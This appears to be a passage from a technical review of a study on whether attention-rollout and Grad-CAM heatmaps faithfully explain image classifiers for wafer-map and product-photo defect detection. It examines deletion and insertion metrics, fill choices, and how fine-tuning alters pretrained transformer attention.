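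| Network and map | Balanced accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Random, deletion | RISE, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.508 | 0.130 |

The Grad-CAM maps of the two convolutional networks did no better than chance, and Swin's did only slightly better. Rollout therefore mostly outperformed maps that contained almost no information about the prediction.

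The ResNet maps show nearly the same bright blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever its class. DenseNet's blobs are in other quadrants and also vary little from wafer to wafer. Jia and colleagues confirmed that both networks had nonzero gradients, and they attribute the problem to Grad-CAM's distance from the decision.

Resolution may explain much of rollout's lead. The standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink a wafer map to 2 by 2 cells, as Swin does. A map with four cells can pick out a quadrant but not a small cluster of failed dies within it. Averaging rollout over the same four quadrants before scoring would show how much of the lead comes from finer detail.

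*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that the deletion curves of two models are not directly comparable if their output probabilities are calibrated differently. This is less of a concern here because the random rankings scored between 0.475 and 0.508 on all four networks, so the networks' probabilities fell at similar rates when zeros replaced arbitrary pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also uses random pixel selection to check how strongly unnatural images affect a score.

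RISE scored well on all four networks, so their predictions depended on particular regions that Grad-CAM missed. Jia and colleagues conclude that the gap between networks comes from the explanation methods rather than from what the networks learned. This is reasonable, but the scale also leaves little room for RISE scores to differ, since three of the four are already below 0.11, the level at which the average curve should end.

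RISE uses nothing from inside the network, yet it was more faithful than every native map, which does not fit the hypothesis in its broad form. Jia and colleagues respond that the hypothesis concerns how the native maps rank against each other, not the best achievable score.

### Accuracy, classes and thresholds

The plain transformer was the least accurate of the four networks and had the best deletion score. Ranking the networks by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, exactly reverses their ranking by deletion score. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and faithfulness are independent. But a reversed ranking of four networks cannot establish independence, and it fits equally well with the idea that weaker classifiers rely on fewer pixels and are easier to explain.

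Jia and colleagues tested this possibility by rescoring only the 140 of 198 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. Rollout scored 0.216 on the transformer, and Grad-CAM scored 0.452 on Swin, 0.499 on ResNet and 0.554 on DenseNet. Mistakes by the transformer therefore don't explain its lead. A weaker classifier could still use simpler evidence when it is right, but the similar RISE scores don't suggest that the transformer's predictions were unusually easy to explain.

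The result also holds for most classes separately. The last column gives the best Grad-CAM score from any of the other three networks.

| Class | Rollout on ViT-Tiny, deletion | Best Grad-CAM, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.073 | 0.367 |
| Donut | 0.091 | 0.312 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.094 | 0.553 |
| Random | 0.105 | 0.282 |
| Edge-Loc (cluster at the edge) | 0.157 | 0.428 |
| Near-full | 0.189 | 0.151 |
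| Loc (cluster elsewhere) | 0.246 | 0.548 |
| Scratch | 0.348 | 0.428 |
| None | 0.593 | 0.609 |

The high scores for "None" are expected, because these wafers have no defect pattern to remove. Leaving this class out lowers rollout's average to 0.163. On near-full wafers, failures cover almost the whole disc, so the order of removal hardly matters and every network scored low.

"Center" and "Edge-Ring" are the most informative pair. A fixed map that was bright in the middle would do well on "Center" and badly on "Edge-Ring", so rollout's low scores on both show that its maps change with the wafer. But they might change only with the class. If all ring-shaped defects look alike, the average rollout map for that class might do as well as the individual wafer's map, and Jia and colleagues did not test this.

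Rollout's maps look convincing for these two classes, with bright patches on the central cluster or around the ring. For "Donut", the bright patches are scattered and do not outline the defect, yet the deletion score is 0.091, so an inspector judging by eye would probably underrate these maps. Across all classes, the rank correlation between the map and the failed dies was only 0.32, versus 0.02 to 0.04 for the Grad-CAM maps.

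The last check measured how much the probability fell after a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels was removed. It guards against a result that depends on one part of the curve.

| Share of pixels removed | ViT-Tiny, rollout | Swin-Tiny | ResNet18 with CBAM | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.362 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.106 |
| 10% | 0.492 | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.142 |
| 20% | 0.589 | 0.210 | 0.136 | 0.238 |

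More than half of the fall at 20% had already happened after the first 5%, so rollout ranked some of the most important patches at the very top. This matters because people look mainly at the brightest part of a heatmap.

Jia and colleagues also report a 95% confidence interval of 0.192 to 0.231 for rollout's deletion score, far below the intervals for the other networks. This interval covers uncertainty from the choice of scored images, but not variation between training runs. The three separate scores are a better guide to that variation, and they are also far below the other networks' scores.

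### Directness and depth

Rollout's deletion score was about 0.30 lower than the average for Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues use other maps of the same transformer to split this advantage into parts. Final-layer attention scored 0.125 lower than Grad-CAM, and they attribute this 42% of the advantage to directness (using attention weights instead of gradients). Rollout scored another 0.156 lower than final-layer attention, and they attribute this 52% to depth (including all 12 layers).

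The remaining 6% is the difference between Grad-CAM's score on the transformer (0.492) and its average on the convolutional networks (0.510), though the paper attributes it to effects that do not add up exactly.

The share for directness depends on a doubtful comparison. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the transformer's last layer. If the map uses the patch tokens at that layer's output, it is blank and the order of removal is arbitrary. Their paper shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this network, and Grad-CAM's score of 0.492 is close to the random ranking's 0.480. The check for non-zero gradients covered only the two convolutional networks.

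If the map was blank, the 42% measures only how much better final-layer attention is than no map at all, and is not evidence about gradients. Gradient-weighted rollout, or Grad-CAM at the input to the last layer, would test directness more fairly. Jia and colleagues also used the Grad-CAM result to argue that the transformer's fine patch grid does not explain rollout's success, but a blank map can't support that argument.

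Measuring improvement over the random ranking avoids the problem. On this test, this network's final-layer attention scored 0.113 better than random and rollout scored 0.269 better, so final-layer attention achieved 42% of rollout's improvement. The other 58% comes from combining the layers.

### The blur-fill reversal

All the results so far depend on zero fill. Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on one trained network per architecture, replacing removed pixels with those from a copy of the wafer map blurred with a Gaussian of standard deviation 3 pixels.

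| Network and map | Zeros | Blur | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.073 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.137 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.472 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.260 |

Rollout fell from first place to third. Swin was slightly worse by Jia and colleagues' figures, although they write that rollout became the worst. In their explanation, zeros remove local evidence completely, while blur may preserve part of the defect's structure. They add that zero fill particularly suits sparse maps made of small patches, so part of rollout's original lead came from the fill.

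The claim that blur preserves evidence is plausible, because a blur of this width spreads each point over about 7 pixels, which would fade a thin scratch but leave a large central cluster or a ring visible. Blur also changes the end of the curve. Zeros reduce every wafer to the same empty image, so the average probability must fall to about 0.11. Blur instead leaves a blurred copy of each wafer, and if the network still classifies these copies correctly, the average will stay high under any ranking.

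A score of 0.693 is therefore hard to interpret alone. If the predicted class had a probability of 0.95 for the intact wafer and 0.60 for the fully blurred one, a steadily falling curve would have to score between those values, and 0.693 would be a good result. If the blurred wafer's probability were 0.30 and a random ranking scored 0.60, the same score would be worse than chance. Jia and colleagues don't report the networks' outputs on fully blurred wafers or the score of a random ranking with blur, so the test shows that rollout lost its lead over the other networks' maps, but not that it fell to chance.

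Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, recommend subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, because the random ranking's score changes with the fill. They call the difference symmetric relevance gain and found that it ranked explanation methods consistently across 40 ways of removing image regions. Picard and colleagues tried the same measure with 10 fills and 12 methods, and the ranking still changed from fill to fill. They suspect the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information.

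For the wafer test, the difference would at least show whether rollout still beat chance with blur. Rollout's difference is 0.468 with zeros, but Jia and colleagues give no insertion scores with blur, so the difference with blur can't be calculated.

The ResNet result is a reason not to read much into the new order of the networks. Its map was a nearly constant blob that did no better than chance when the fill was zeros, yet it came first when the fill was blur. A map that barely changes from wafer to wafer is a poor guide to individual predictions, whatever the fill. More likely, blur disturbs this ResNet more than it disturbs the other networks, in which case almost any map would have given it a low score.

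The other half of the explanation, that zeros favour sparse maps of small patches, fits the evidence less well. RISE's maps are smooth and built from cells 8 pixels wide, yet with zeros they scored far better than rollout. Final-layer attention uses the same 4-pixel patches as rollout and scored 0.156 worse. If square holes disrupted the network regardless of where they were, these two attention maps should have scored about the same. The location of the holes therefore mattered, although some of the fall may still have occurred because the network wasn't trained on images with holes.

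Filling with the value of a passing die would be a better test. It would remove a failed die without making a hole, and the wafer would gradually turn into a plausible example of "None". Wafers that the network already classifies as "None" would need separate treatment. Another option is to copy the missing region from a random training image, which is one of the fills Blücher and colleagues include. Most training wafers belong to "None", so the copied pieces would usually show no defect pattern.

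### The distance from RISE

In the network with all the scores available, rollout closes about 67% of the gap between the random ranking and RISE on deletion and 62% on insertion. Attention trained from scratch therefore contained a good deal of information about which patches supported the prediction, but RISE ranked them much better with the same fill.

RISE has an advantage in this particular test, because it also sets hidden pixels to zero. Picard and colleagues show how close the two procedures are for a linear classifier with the score $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$. If each pixel is visible in half of the masks, the average score over the masks that show pixel $i$ is

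$$b + \tfrac12 \sum_j w_j x_j + \tfrac12 w_i x_i.$$

Only the last term differs between pixels, so RISE ranks them by $w_i x_i$. This is how much the score falls when pixel $i$ is set to zero, so no other ranking can have a better deletion score with zero fill. A real network is not linear, but RISE and the deletion test still measure nearly the same thing. Rollout uses no fill. Jia and colleagues did not score RISE with a blur fill, so RISE's lead could be smaller under another fill.

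Rollout falls short partly because, in most classes, its maps also have bright patches near the wafer's circular border. Jia and colleagues think these patches reflect the change from wafer to background rather than evidence for a class. Removing them early uses up steps without weakening the prediction much.

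## Attention pretrained on ImageNet: the product-defect test

Jia and colleagues ran the second half of their audit on photographs of manufactured products, using networks that all started from ImageNet weights. Their claim about inherited attention comes from this half, which they call an exploratory study of the limits of the native-readout hypothesis. For it, they trained one network per architecture instead of three.

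### Photographs and networks

The photographs come from MVTec AD, a dataset that the machine-vision company MVTec published to benchmark anomaly detection in industrial inspection. It covers fifteen categories of objects and textures, including transistors, metal nuts and leather, and includes pixel-level outlines of every defect. Anomaly detectors usually learn what normal parts look like and flag anything else, so the official training set contains no defects. It has 3,629 normal images, and the official test set has 467 normal and 1,258 anomalous ones, according to *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024).

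An ordinary classifier needs examples of both classes, so Jia and colleagues pooled all 5,354 photographs and split them again at random. They used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with the same proportion of defective parts in each. The classifier has only two outputs, "good" and "defective", for all fifteen categories.

The pretrained plain transformer, DeiT-Tiny, has the same number of layers, number of heads and token length as the wafer transformer. The photographs are 256 pixels wide and its patches are 16 pixels wide, so each photograph yields 256 patches, the same number as each wafer map. Network size and attention-map resolution therefore can't explain a difference between the two tests. Jia and colleagues don't mention freezing any layers, so fine-tuning presumably updated the attention weights too.

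DeiT-Tiny reached a balanced accuracy of 87.2%, the lowest of the four networks. Together with its plain accuracy of 91.7%, this implies it recognised about 96% of the good parts but only 79% of the defective ones.

### The scores

Jia and colleagues report scores for 200 photographs of defective products, using the same settings as in the wafer test, including the zero fill. Because the dataset includes defect outlines, they also measured overlap, which is the area shared by the bright part of the map and the marked defect, divided by the total area the two cover together.

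| Network | Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| | Final-layer attention | 0.857 | Not reported | Not reported |
| | RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| | RISE | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.162 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
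| | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.165 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| | RISE | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.206 |

Rollout on the plain transformer has the worst deletion score of the four native maps in this test, although it had the best on wafer maps. It is also the only native map with a worse deletion score than RISE on the same network, but its insertion score is better than RISE's.

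### The argument for partial alignment

From these results, Jia and colleagues conclude that "native attention matrices appear only partially aligned with the fine-tuned decision boundary". They add that training from scratch on wafer maps appears to have produced better-aligned attention. Their reasoning has five steps, the last of which they leave mostly implicit:

1. RISE measures how the network's output responds to altered images, so its map reflects the fine-tuned decision.
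2. RISE has a better deletion score than rollout, so rollout misses part of what the decision depends on.
3. Rollout has a better deletion score than final-layer attention. Combining the layers therefore helps, and the main fault lies in the attention matrices.
4. On wafer maps, where the transformer started from random weights, rollout had a much better deletion score (0.211).
5. The difference between the two datasets comes at least partly from pretraining.

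Jia and colleagues write that the result has several possible explanations, including the transformer's lower accuracy, the mismatch between ImageNet and industrial photographs, and the structure of the task. They say their data can't separate these explanations.

### RISE as the reference

The argument depends on RISE being a good guide to what the network used. Jia and colleagues report no random ranking for these photographs, but their scores allow a rough comparison with one. The insertion and deletion tests used the same fill, so a random ranking's insertion score minus its deletion score would average zero. The table gives this difference for each map, calculated for this report from their scores.

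| Network and dataset | Native map, insertion minus deletion | RISE, insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, photographs | 0.085 | 0.136 |
| Swin-Tiny, photographs | 0.400 | 0.218 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, photographs | 0.433 | 0.019 |
| DenseNet121, photographs | 0.273 | −0.001 |
| ViT-Tiny, wafer maps (one seed) | 0.468 | 0.725 |

On two of the four pretrained networks, RISE did about as well as chance. It did better than chance on DeiT-Tiny, but far worse than Grad-CAM did on the other networks. Jia and colleagues take RISE's high deletion scores on these photographs as a sign of limited faithfulness. That is hard to reconcile with using RISE to judge rollout, and it weakens their advice to validate the heatmaps of pretrained models with RISE. An inspector who followed that advice with this DenseNet would have rejected a useful Grad-CAM map because it disagreed with a RISE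 map that was no better than random.

Jia and colleagues suggest that RISE did badly because pretrained networks carry over very different features from ImageNet. A simpler possibility is that the networks classified nearly every half-hidden photograph as defective, which would leave the RISE map mostly noise.

One can defend the argument without assuming that RISE is good, because any ranking with a better deletion score shows that rollout's ranking is not the best possible. This defense is correct but makes the conclusion very weak. RISE also beat rollout on the wafer maps, so by this standard the from-scratch attention was also only partially aligned.

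### The same gap on both datasets

For the plain transformer, RISE has the best deletion score on both datasets, rollout the second best and final-layer attention the worst. Jia and colleagues write that the pattern reverses on the photographs, but it does so only for the other three networks, where Grad-CAM did worse than RISE on wafer maps and better on photographs.

The gap between rollout and RISE also hardly changed. The gap in deletion scores was 0.114 for the pretrained transformer and 0.128 for the wafer transformer trained with the same seed. Measured by insertion minus deletion, rollout achieved 62% of RISE's improvement over chance on the photographs and 65% on the wafer maps. Jia and colleagues compare rollout's absolute scores across the datasets, not these gaps.

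Rollout fell from 0.468 to 0.085 and RISE from 0.725 to 0.136, a drop of about four fifths in each. If pretraining had left attention misaligned with the decision and the test had worked equally well, rollout should have fallen while RISE stayed high. The most likely cause of both drops is something about the photographs, the classifier or the fill that makes every ranking of this network's patches score poorly. Attention could also have become less aligned. The equal ratios don't rule that out, because a RISE map that is mostly noise is a low standard to compare rollout against.

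The small differences are also somewhat uncertain, because Jia and colleagues give no spread for these scores. If the scores vary between photographs as much as rollout's deletion scores varied between wafers (a standard deviation of 0.233), each average over 200 photographs has a standard error of about 0.016. The gap of 0.114 would then be too large to come from the choice of photographs. But all the photographs went through the same trained network, and a second fine-tuning run could give a different gap.

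### RISE with finer masks

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with finer grids on 50 photographs to check whether the coarse 8 by 8 masks had caused RISE's poor results.

| Network | 8 by 8 (200 photographs) | 16 by 16 (50 photographs) | 32 by 32 (50 photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
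| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |

They conclude that coarse masks are not the problem, since finer ones did not help consistently. But with either finer grid, RISE's deletion score for the transformer is worse than rollout's 0.770, which they do not discuss. The claim that RISE outperforms attention on the pretrained network therefore holds only for deletion, and only with the coarsest of the three grids.

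Effects are harder to estimate on finer grids. Going from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 raises the number of cells from 64 to 1,024, but the number of masks stays at 4,000, so the same random errors hide the smaller effects of individual cells. The finer maps may just be noisier, which would make the coarse grid the fairer reference. The comparison is also uneven because Jia and colleagues did not rescore rollout on the 50 photographs.

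Those 50 photographs seem unusual. The transformer misses about 21% of defective test photographs, so a random 50 should include about ten that it calls "good". If the network calls the all-zero image "defective", removing pixels must eventually flip each of those predictions, which lowers the average score. A score of 0.989 is too high to allow for more than very few such flips. The 50 photographs may have come from one or two easy product categories, or from images the network had already seen in training.

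### An all-zero image that counts as defective

All eight insertion scores for the photographs are between 0.79 and 0.95, probably because the networks already classify the all-zero image, where insertion starts, as "defective". A curve that started near zero could average that much only if it rose almost immediately.

DeiT-Tiny's score of 0.989 makes it close to certain that the network called the all-zero image defective. With 20 equal steps and the trapezoid rule, the last point of the curve has a weight of one fortieth in the score. Even if the average probability had been exactly 1 at every earlier step, the last point would have to be at least 0.56 for the score to reach 0.989. That point is the network's output for the all-zero image, which is the same for every photograph. The network must therefore have called that image defective, as long as it called most of the 50 photographs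 defective. Insertion scores alone would not establish this, and no such bound follows for the other three networks.

This result is unsurprising because the training photographs of good parts show fifteen familiar products, and an empty rectangle resembles none of them. A partly filled photograph may also look defective, since a flat square on a metal nut can resemble a stain or a hole. In that case, removing the patch with the scratch replaces one defect with another. Deletion still has some use (Grad-CAM brought the ResNet's average down to 0.413), but a high score no longer shows that the map missed the evidence.

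The same mechanism could explain why, for the transformer, RISE scored lower than rollout on both tests, which is good for deletion and bad for insertion. RISE maps are smooth, so deletion removes large connected regions, while rollout's bright patches are often scattered and leave many separate holes. If many small holes raise the probability of "defective" more than one large hole does, rollout will score higher on both tests. The finer RISE grids also scatter the holes, and they raised the deletion score, which fits this explanation.

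If that is what happened, part of RISE's lead on deletion comes from the shape of its map, regardless of which patches mattered. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes much of this effect, because both tests cut the photograph along the same lines. With this subtraction, RISE's lead over rollout shrinks from 0.114 to 0.051. The explanation is still a conjecture, but scoring shuffled versions of each map that keep the same patchiness would test it.

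Jia and colleagues report filling the holes with zeros on both datasets, but they don't say whether they did this before or after normalisation, so the holes may be black or ImageNet's average colour, a brownish grey. Their evaluation code is public, so anyone can check this and classify the all-zero image directly. The predicted class may differ between fine-tuning runs. If the classifier from another run labelled the all-zero image "good", the curves for most photographs would end near zero, and all the deletion scores could be much lower even if the attention were equally faithful.

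### Which photographs they scored

Jia and colleagues report 200 defective test samples, but 15% of the 1,258 defective photographs is about 189.

The explanation may be harmless: they may have asked for 200 samples and scored the 189 that existed. In the wafer test they also asked for 200, obtained 198 because of rounding, and still wrote 200 in several places. Alternatively, the evaluation may have drawn on MVTec's official test set, which contains all 1,258 defective photographs. About 70% of those went into the new training set, so the network would have trained on roughly 140 of the 200 images. Networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, and greater confidence keeps the deletion curve high. The public code should settle this too.

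If the photographs did come from the new test set, about 40 of them were missed defects. For these, Jia and colleagues tracked the probability of "good" while removing pixels from the image of a visibly defective part. A faithful map of that decision should highlight whatever made the part look normal, which may not be the defect. The averages combine these cases with correctly recognised defects, in proportions that differ between networks. By the same calculation from the accuracy figures, the ResNet missed about 15% of the defective parts and the other two networks about 11%. Jia and colleagues repeated the wafer-map analysis on images that every network classified correctly, but they report no such check for the photographs.

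### Overlap with the marked defects

Rollout overlapped the marked defects more than any other map, scoring 0.244 compared with 0.116 for RISE on the same network. Jia and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention is "spatially aware but not decision-precise", meaning that it covers the defect but does not precisely rank the pixels behind the decision.

Another reading is that the network relies on the defect, rollout correctly highlights it, and the deletion test misses this because the zeros also look like a defect. Overlap doesn't show which reading is correct.

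The overlap scores are also hard to interpret on their own. According to the paper's list of settings, Jia and colleagues counted the brightest half of each map as highlighted, so the highest possible score is twice the defect's share of the photograph. If a defect covers 15% of the photograph, a map that highlights all of it scores 0.30, and a map that highlights a random half of the photograph scores about 0.13. For defects of that size, rollout would be doing well and RISE would be doing slightly worse than chance.

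An average of 0.244 is possible under this setting only if the defects cover at least 12% of the photographs on average. If they cover less, the threshold must have been different, for example half of the map's maximum value. The defect outlines are public, so the average coverage is easy to check.

### What rollout leaves out

Even if RISE did rank the patches better than rollout, the attention matrices could still be well adapted to the new task, because fine-tuning may have encoded much of the new decision in parts that rollout ignores, such as the value vectors and the classification head. Rollout's lead over final-layer attention (0.087 on deletion) shows that earlier layers contain useful information, but not that the attention weights cause its remaining gap with RISE.

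RISE also uses class information and rollout does not, a difference that seemed to matter in the breast MRI study. Jia and colleagues did not score a gradient-weighted rollout of DeiT-Tiny, which would have given some idea of how much the difference matters on the product photographs.

These omissions affect rollout whether or not the network was pretrained, so they alone could explain why rollout trails RISE by similar proportions on both datasets.

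### What changed along with pretraining

Even reliable scores would not settle the last step of the argument, because the two tests differ in much more than the starting weights.

| | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | ImageNet |
| Images | 64 pixels wide, one channel | 256 pixels wide, colour |
| Training images | About 121,000 | 3,748 |
| Classes | 9 | 2 |
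| Balanced accuracy of the plain transformer | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Trained networks per architecture | 3 | 1 |
| Scored images | 22 per class for each network | Defective parts only |
| What a zero pixel shows | The background around the wafer | Black or an average colour |

Several of these differences, most clearly the number of classes, could raise the deletion score without changing how well attention fits the decision. The average deletion curve should end near 0.11 on the balanced wafer sample, but well above 0.5 on a sample of defective parts if the network classifies the all-zero image as defective. The difference between 0.211 and 0.770 is therefore weak evidence about attention.

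Resolution probably explains much of the change in the other networks' ranking. Their Grad-CAM maps had 4 cells on a wafer map and 64 on a photograph, while rollout had 256 patches on both. Jia and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM may benefit from pretrained features that suit texture anomalies, but a finer map alone could have raised it above chance. Rollout may have fallen from first place to last among the native maps because the others improved.

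They also propose that the transformer's lower accuracy made its attention less focused on the regions that matter. On wafer maps, the plain transformer was also the least accurate network but had the best deletion score, and they argued there that accuracy and faithfulness are independent. Low accuracy may still matter on the photographs, but the audit gives no consistent reason to expect it.

Testing the claim requires comparing two transformers on the same images, one pretrained and one trained from scratch. On the photographs, the from-scratch transformer reached a balanced accuracy of only 55%, and Jia and colleagues did not score its attention maps. They did not fine-tune a pretrained transformer on the wafer maps. The audit therefore covers only a pretrained transformer on photographs and a from-scratch transformer on wafer maps, which differ in both dataset and starting weights.

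## What fine-tuning keeps and changes in pretrained attention

The argument for partial alignment depends on much of the attention learned on ImageNet surviving fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues argued from deletion scores and did not compare the network's attention before and after fine-tuning, which would take only two forward passes per photograph. Experiments on other transformers suggest that early layers keep most of their pretrained attention and later layers change more. In other experiments, researchers deliberately reused pretrained attention and showed how much it can help a new classifier even when it contains no information about the new task.

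### Measuring the change

A comparison of attention before and after fine-tuning should use the attention matrices rather than the weights that produce them. Multiplying a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix and its key matrix by the inverse transpose leaves every query-key product unchanged, so two networks can have very different weights and identical attention. Attention can also change in a layer whose query and key matrices stay fixed, because its input from the layers below has changed.

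Both networks need the same images at the same size, so the pretrained network also needs interpolated position embeddings if fine-tuning used larger photographs.

Because each row of attention weights sums to one, a measure of distance between probability distributions is a natural choice. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two rows $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j},\qquad m_j=\tfrac12(p_j+q_j).$$

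The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is 0 if they are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they put their weight on entirely different patches. If fine-tuning changes the weights on three patches from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the divergence is 0.10. This is only 15% of the maximum, even though the brightest patch has changed. For heatmaps, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings of patches is therefore a useful additional measure.

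Comparing heads is harder, because a layer's output doesn't depend on their order. Head 3 in one network may do the work of head 7 in another. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tried four solutions on transformers with 24 layers of 16 heads:

- comparing heads with the same number;
- pairing the heads one to one so that the total divergence is as small as possible;
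- comparing each head with its closest match, even if several heads share that match;
- averaging the heads first and comparing the averages.

A fine-tuned network keeps the pretrained network's head order, so the first method is reasonable for comparing a network before and after fine-tuning. Comparing it with a network trained from scratch requires one of the other methods.

None of the four comparisons is fully reliable. Suppose two networks each have a two-headed layer that averages the whole image. The heads cover the top and bottom halves in one network, and the left and right halves in the other. With suitable value vectors, both layers produce exactly the same output, but any head from one network has a divergence of 0.35, half the maximum, from any head in the other. Averaging each layer's heads before comparing them gives the correct divergence of zero. However, averaging fails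 if a network has an idle head whose value vectors are zero, since that head's attention still counts toward the average. Rollout also averages the heads, so the averaged comparison is the most relevant one for a rollout map.

Two simpler measures describe the kind of change. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$D_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert,$$

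where $r_i$ is the position of patch $i$ in the image. (The class token has no position, so this applies only to the patches' rows.) Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention:

$$H=-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j.$$

The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of patches. It is 256 if attention is uniform over 256 patches, and 1 if all attention is on one patch. Both measures can stay the same when attention changes. For example, if a head's attention moves from the scratch to an equally small region in a corner, its entropy doesn't change.

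A divergence should also be compared with baselines. Two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds show how much attention varies by chance, and a network trained from scratch on the same images shows how different attention can be without pretraining. If the fine-tuned network's attention is much closer to the pretrained network's than to the from-scratch network's, much of the pretrained attention has survived.

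### Early layers keep more than late ones

Li and colleagues took an image transformer pretrained to fill in masked patches (masked autoencoding, or MAE) and compared it before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification. The attention diverged more in later layers, whichever way they matched the heads. The network's features likewise stayed very similar in the early layers and changed significantly in the second half.

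Part of this pattern comes from the training recipe. Li and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay, which gives each layer a lower learning rate than the layer above it. With a factor of 0.75 per layer, which they list for another experiment, the first of 24 layers has a learning rate about 1/750 of the last layer's. The early layers could hardly have changed much. Fine-tuning with the same learning rate everywhere might change them more, so a before-and-after comparison should state which schedule it used.

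Researchers saw a similar pattern earlier in BERT, a language model, where fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers. It also appears in models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained EEG transformers and compared attention before and after in the two most accurate ones, REVE and NeuroRVQ. Fine-tuning barely changed attention in the early blocks (layers). The table gives the block where each model's attention maps began to differ.

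| Task | REVE (22 blocks) | NeuroRVQ (12 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Executed movements | 16, with small differences earlier | About 5 |
| Imagined movements | 6 | About 5 |
| Response to a visual stimulus | 4 | About 5 |
| Eyes open or closed | No clear point | About 8 |

The same network therefore kept its pretrained attention through most of its depth for one task and through only a few blocks for another. REVE's attention hardly changed when it was fine-tuned to tell open eyes from closed ones. Širca and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on each block's output, and for this task the classifiers worked about as well before fine-tuning as after. The pretrained network already had the information the task required, so its attention needed little change.

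Fine-tuning can change attention without improving it. After fine-tuning on executed movements, attention in REVE's later blocks concentrated on the central electrodes, where neuroscientists expect movement signals. Attention in NeuroRVQ's middle blocks did the same, but in its last blocks it shifted towards the back of the head. A map from the last block alone would have suggested that fine-tuning moved NeuroRVQ's attention away from the evidence.

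Those last blocks may have mattered little to the prediction, despite the large changes in their attention. When Širca and colleagues removed the later blocks and fine-tuned the rest, NeuroRVQ came close to its full accuracy with 6 of its 12 blocks and REVE with 14 of its 22.

The maps were judged by eye, without a similarity score, and each was an average over many recordings, so the early blocks may be less alike than they look. Attention could have changed on individual recordings while the average stayed the same.

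*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda et al., 2023) studied a different property, invariance, meaning that a layer responds the same way to different inputs. It found that pretraining gives the shallow layers invariances that transfer to new tasks, and that fine-tuning compresses invariances from deeper layers towards shallower ones. Attention patterns may not move this way, but if they do, comparing layer 9 before and after fine-tuning, for example, would show a large change even though its old pattern still exists in layer 7. Comparing each fine-tuned layer with every pretrained layer would reveal such a shift.

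### Does ImageNet's position bias carry over?

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the frame, so a classifier trained on their photographs can learn to favour the centre. If a fine-tuned classifier inherits this preference, the preference would be easy to mistake for good attention on product photographs, where the part is often in the middle too.

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured how much a transformer relies on position. Their method, Position-SHAP, builds on SHAP, which estimates the contribution of each input by replacing different combinations of inputs and recording the output. To replace the position embeddings, they shuffle them among the patches. If $\phi_P$ is the contribution of the position embeddings and $\phi_I$ that of the image, the score is

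$$\frac{\phi_P}{\phi_P+\phi_I}.$$

A small transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2 for position bias. Bruintjes and van Gemert call this medium-low, but it was higher than the scores of models trained on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset in which position is unrelated to class. They conclude that models learn some position bias from ImageNet pretraining and that this bias carries over to the fine-tuned models.

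Their own comparison makes the second half of that conclusion uncertain. The fine-tuned models showed slightly less position bias than models trained from scratch on the same datasets. Inheritance could explain this on a dataset such as SVHN, where the task is to read the middle digit of a house number, because a starting point of 0.2 could keep the fine-tuned model's bias below the level useful for the task. But on EuroSAT, inheritance should leave the fine-tuned model with more bias than one trained from scratch, and the overall trend shows no sign of that. Bruintjes and van Gemert suggest that fine-tuned models may have trouble readjusting their position bias to the new dataset.

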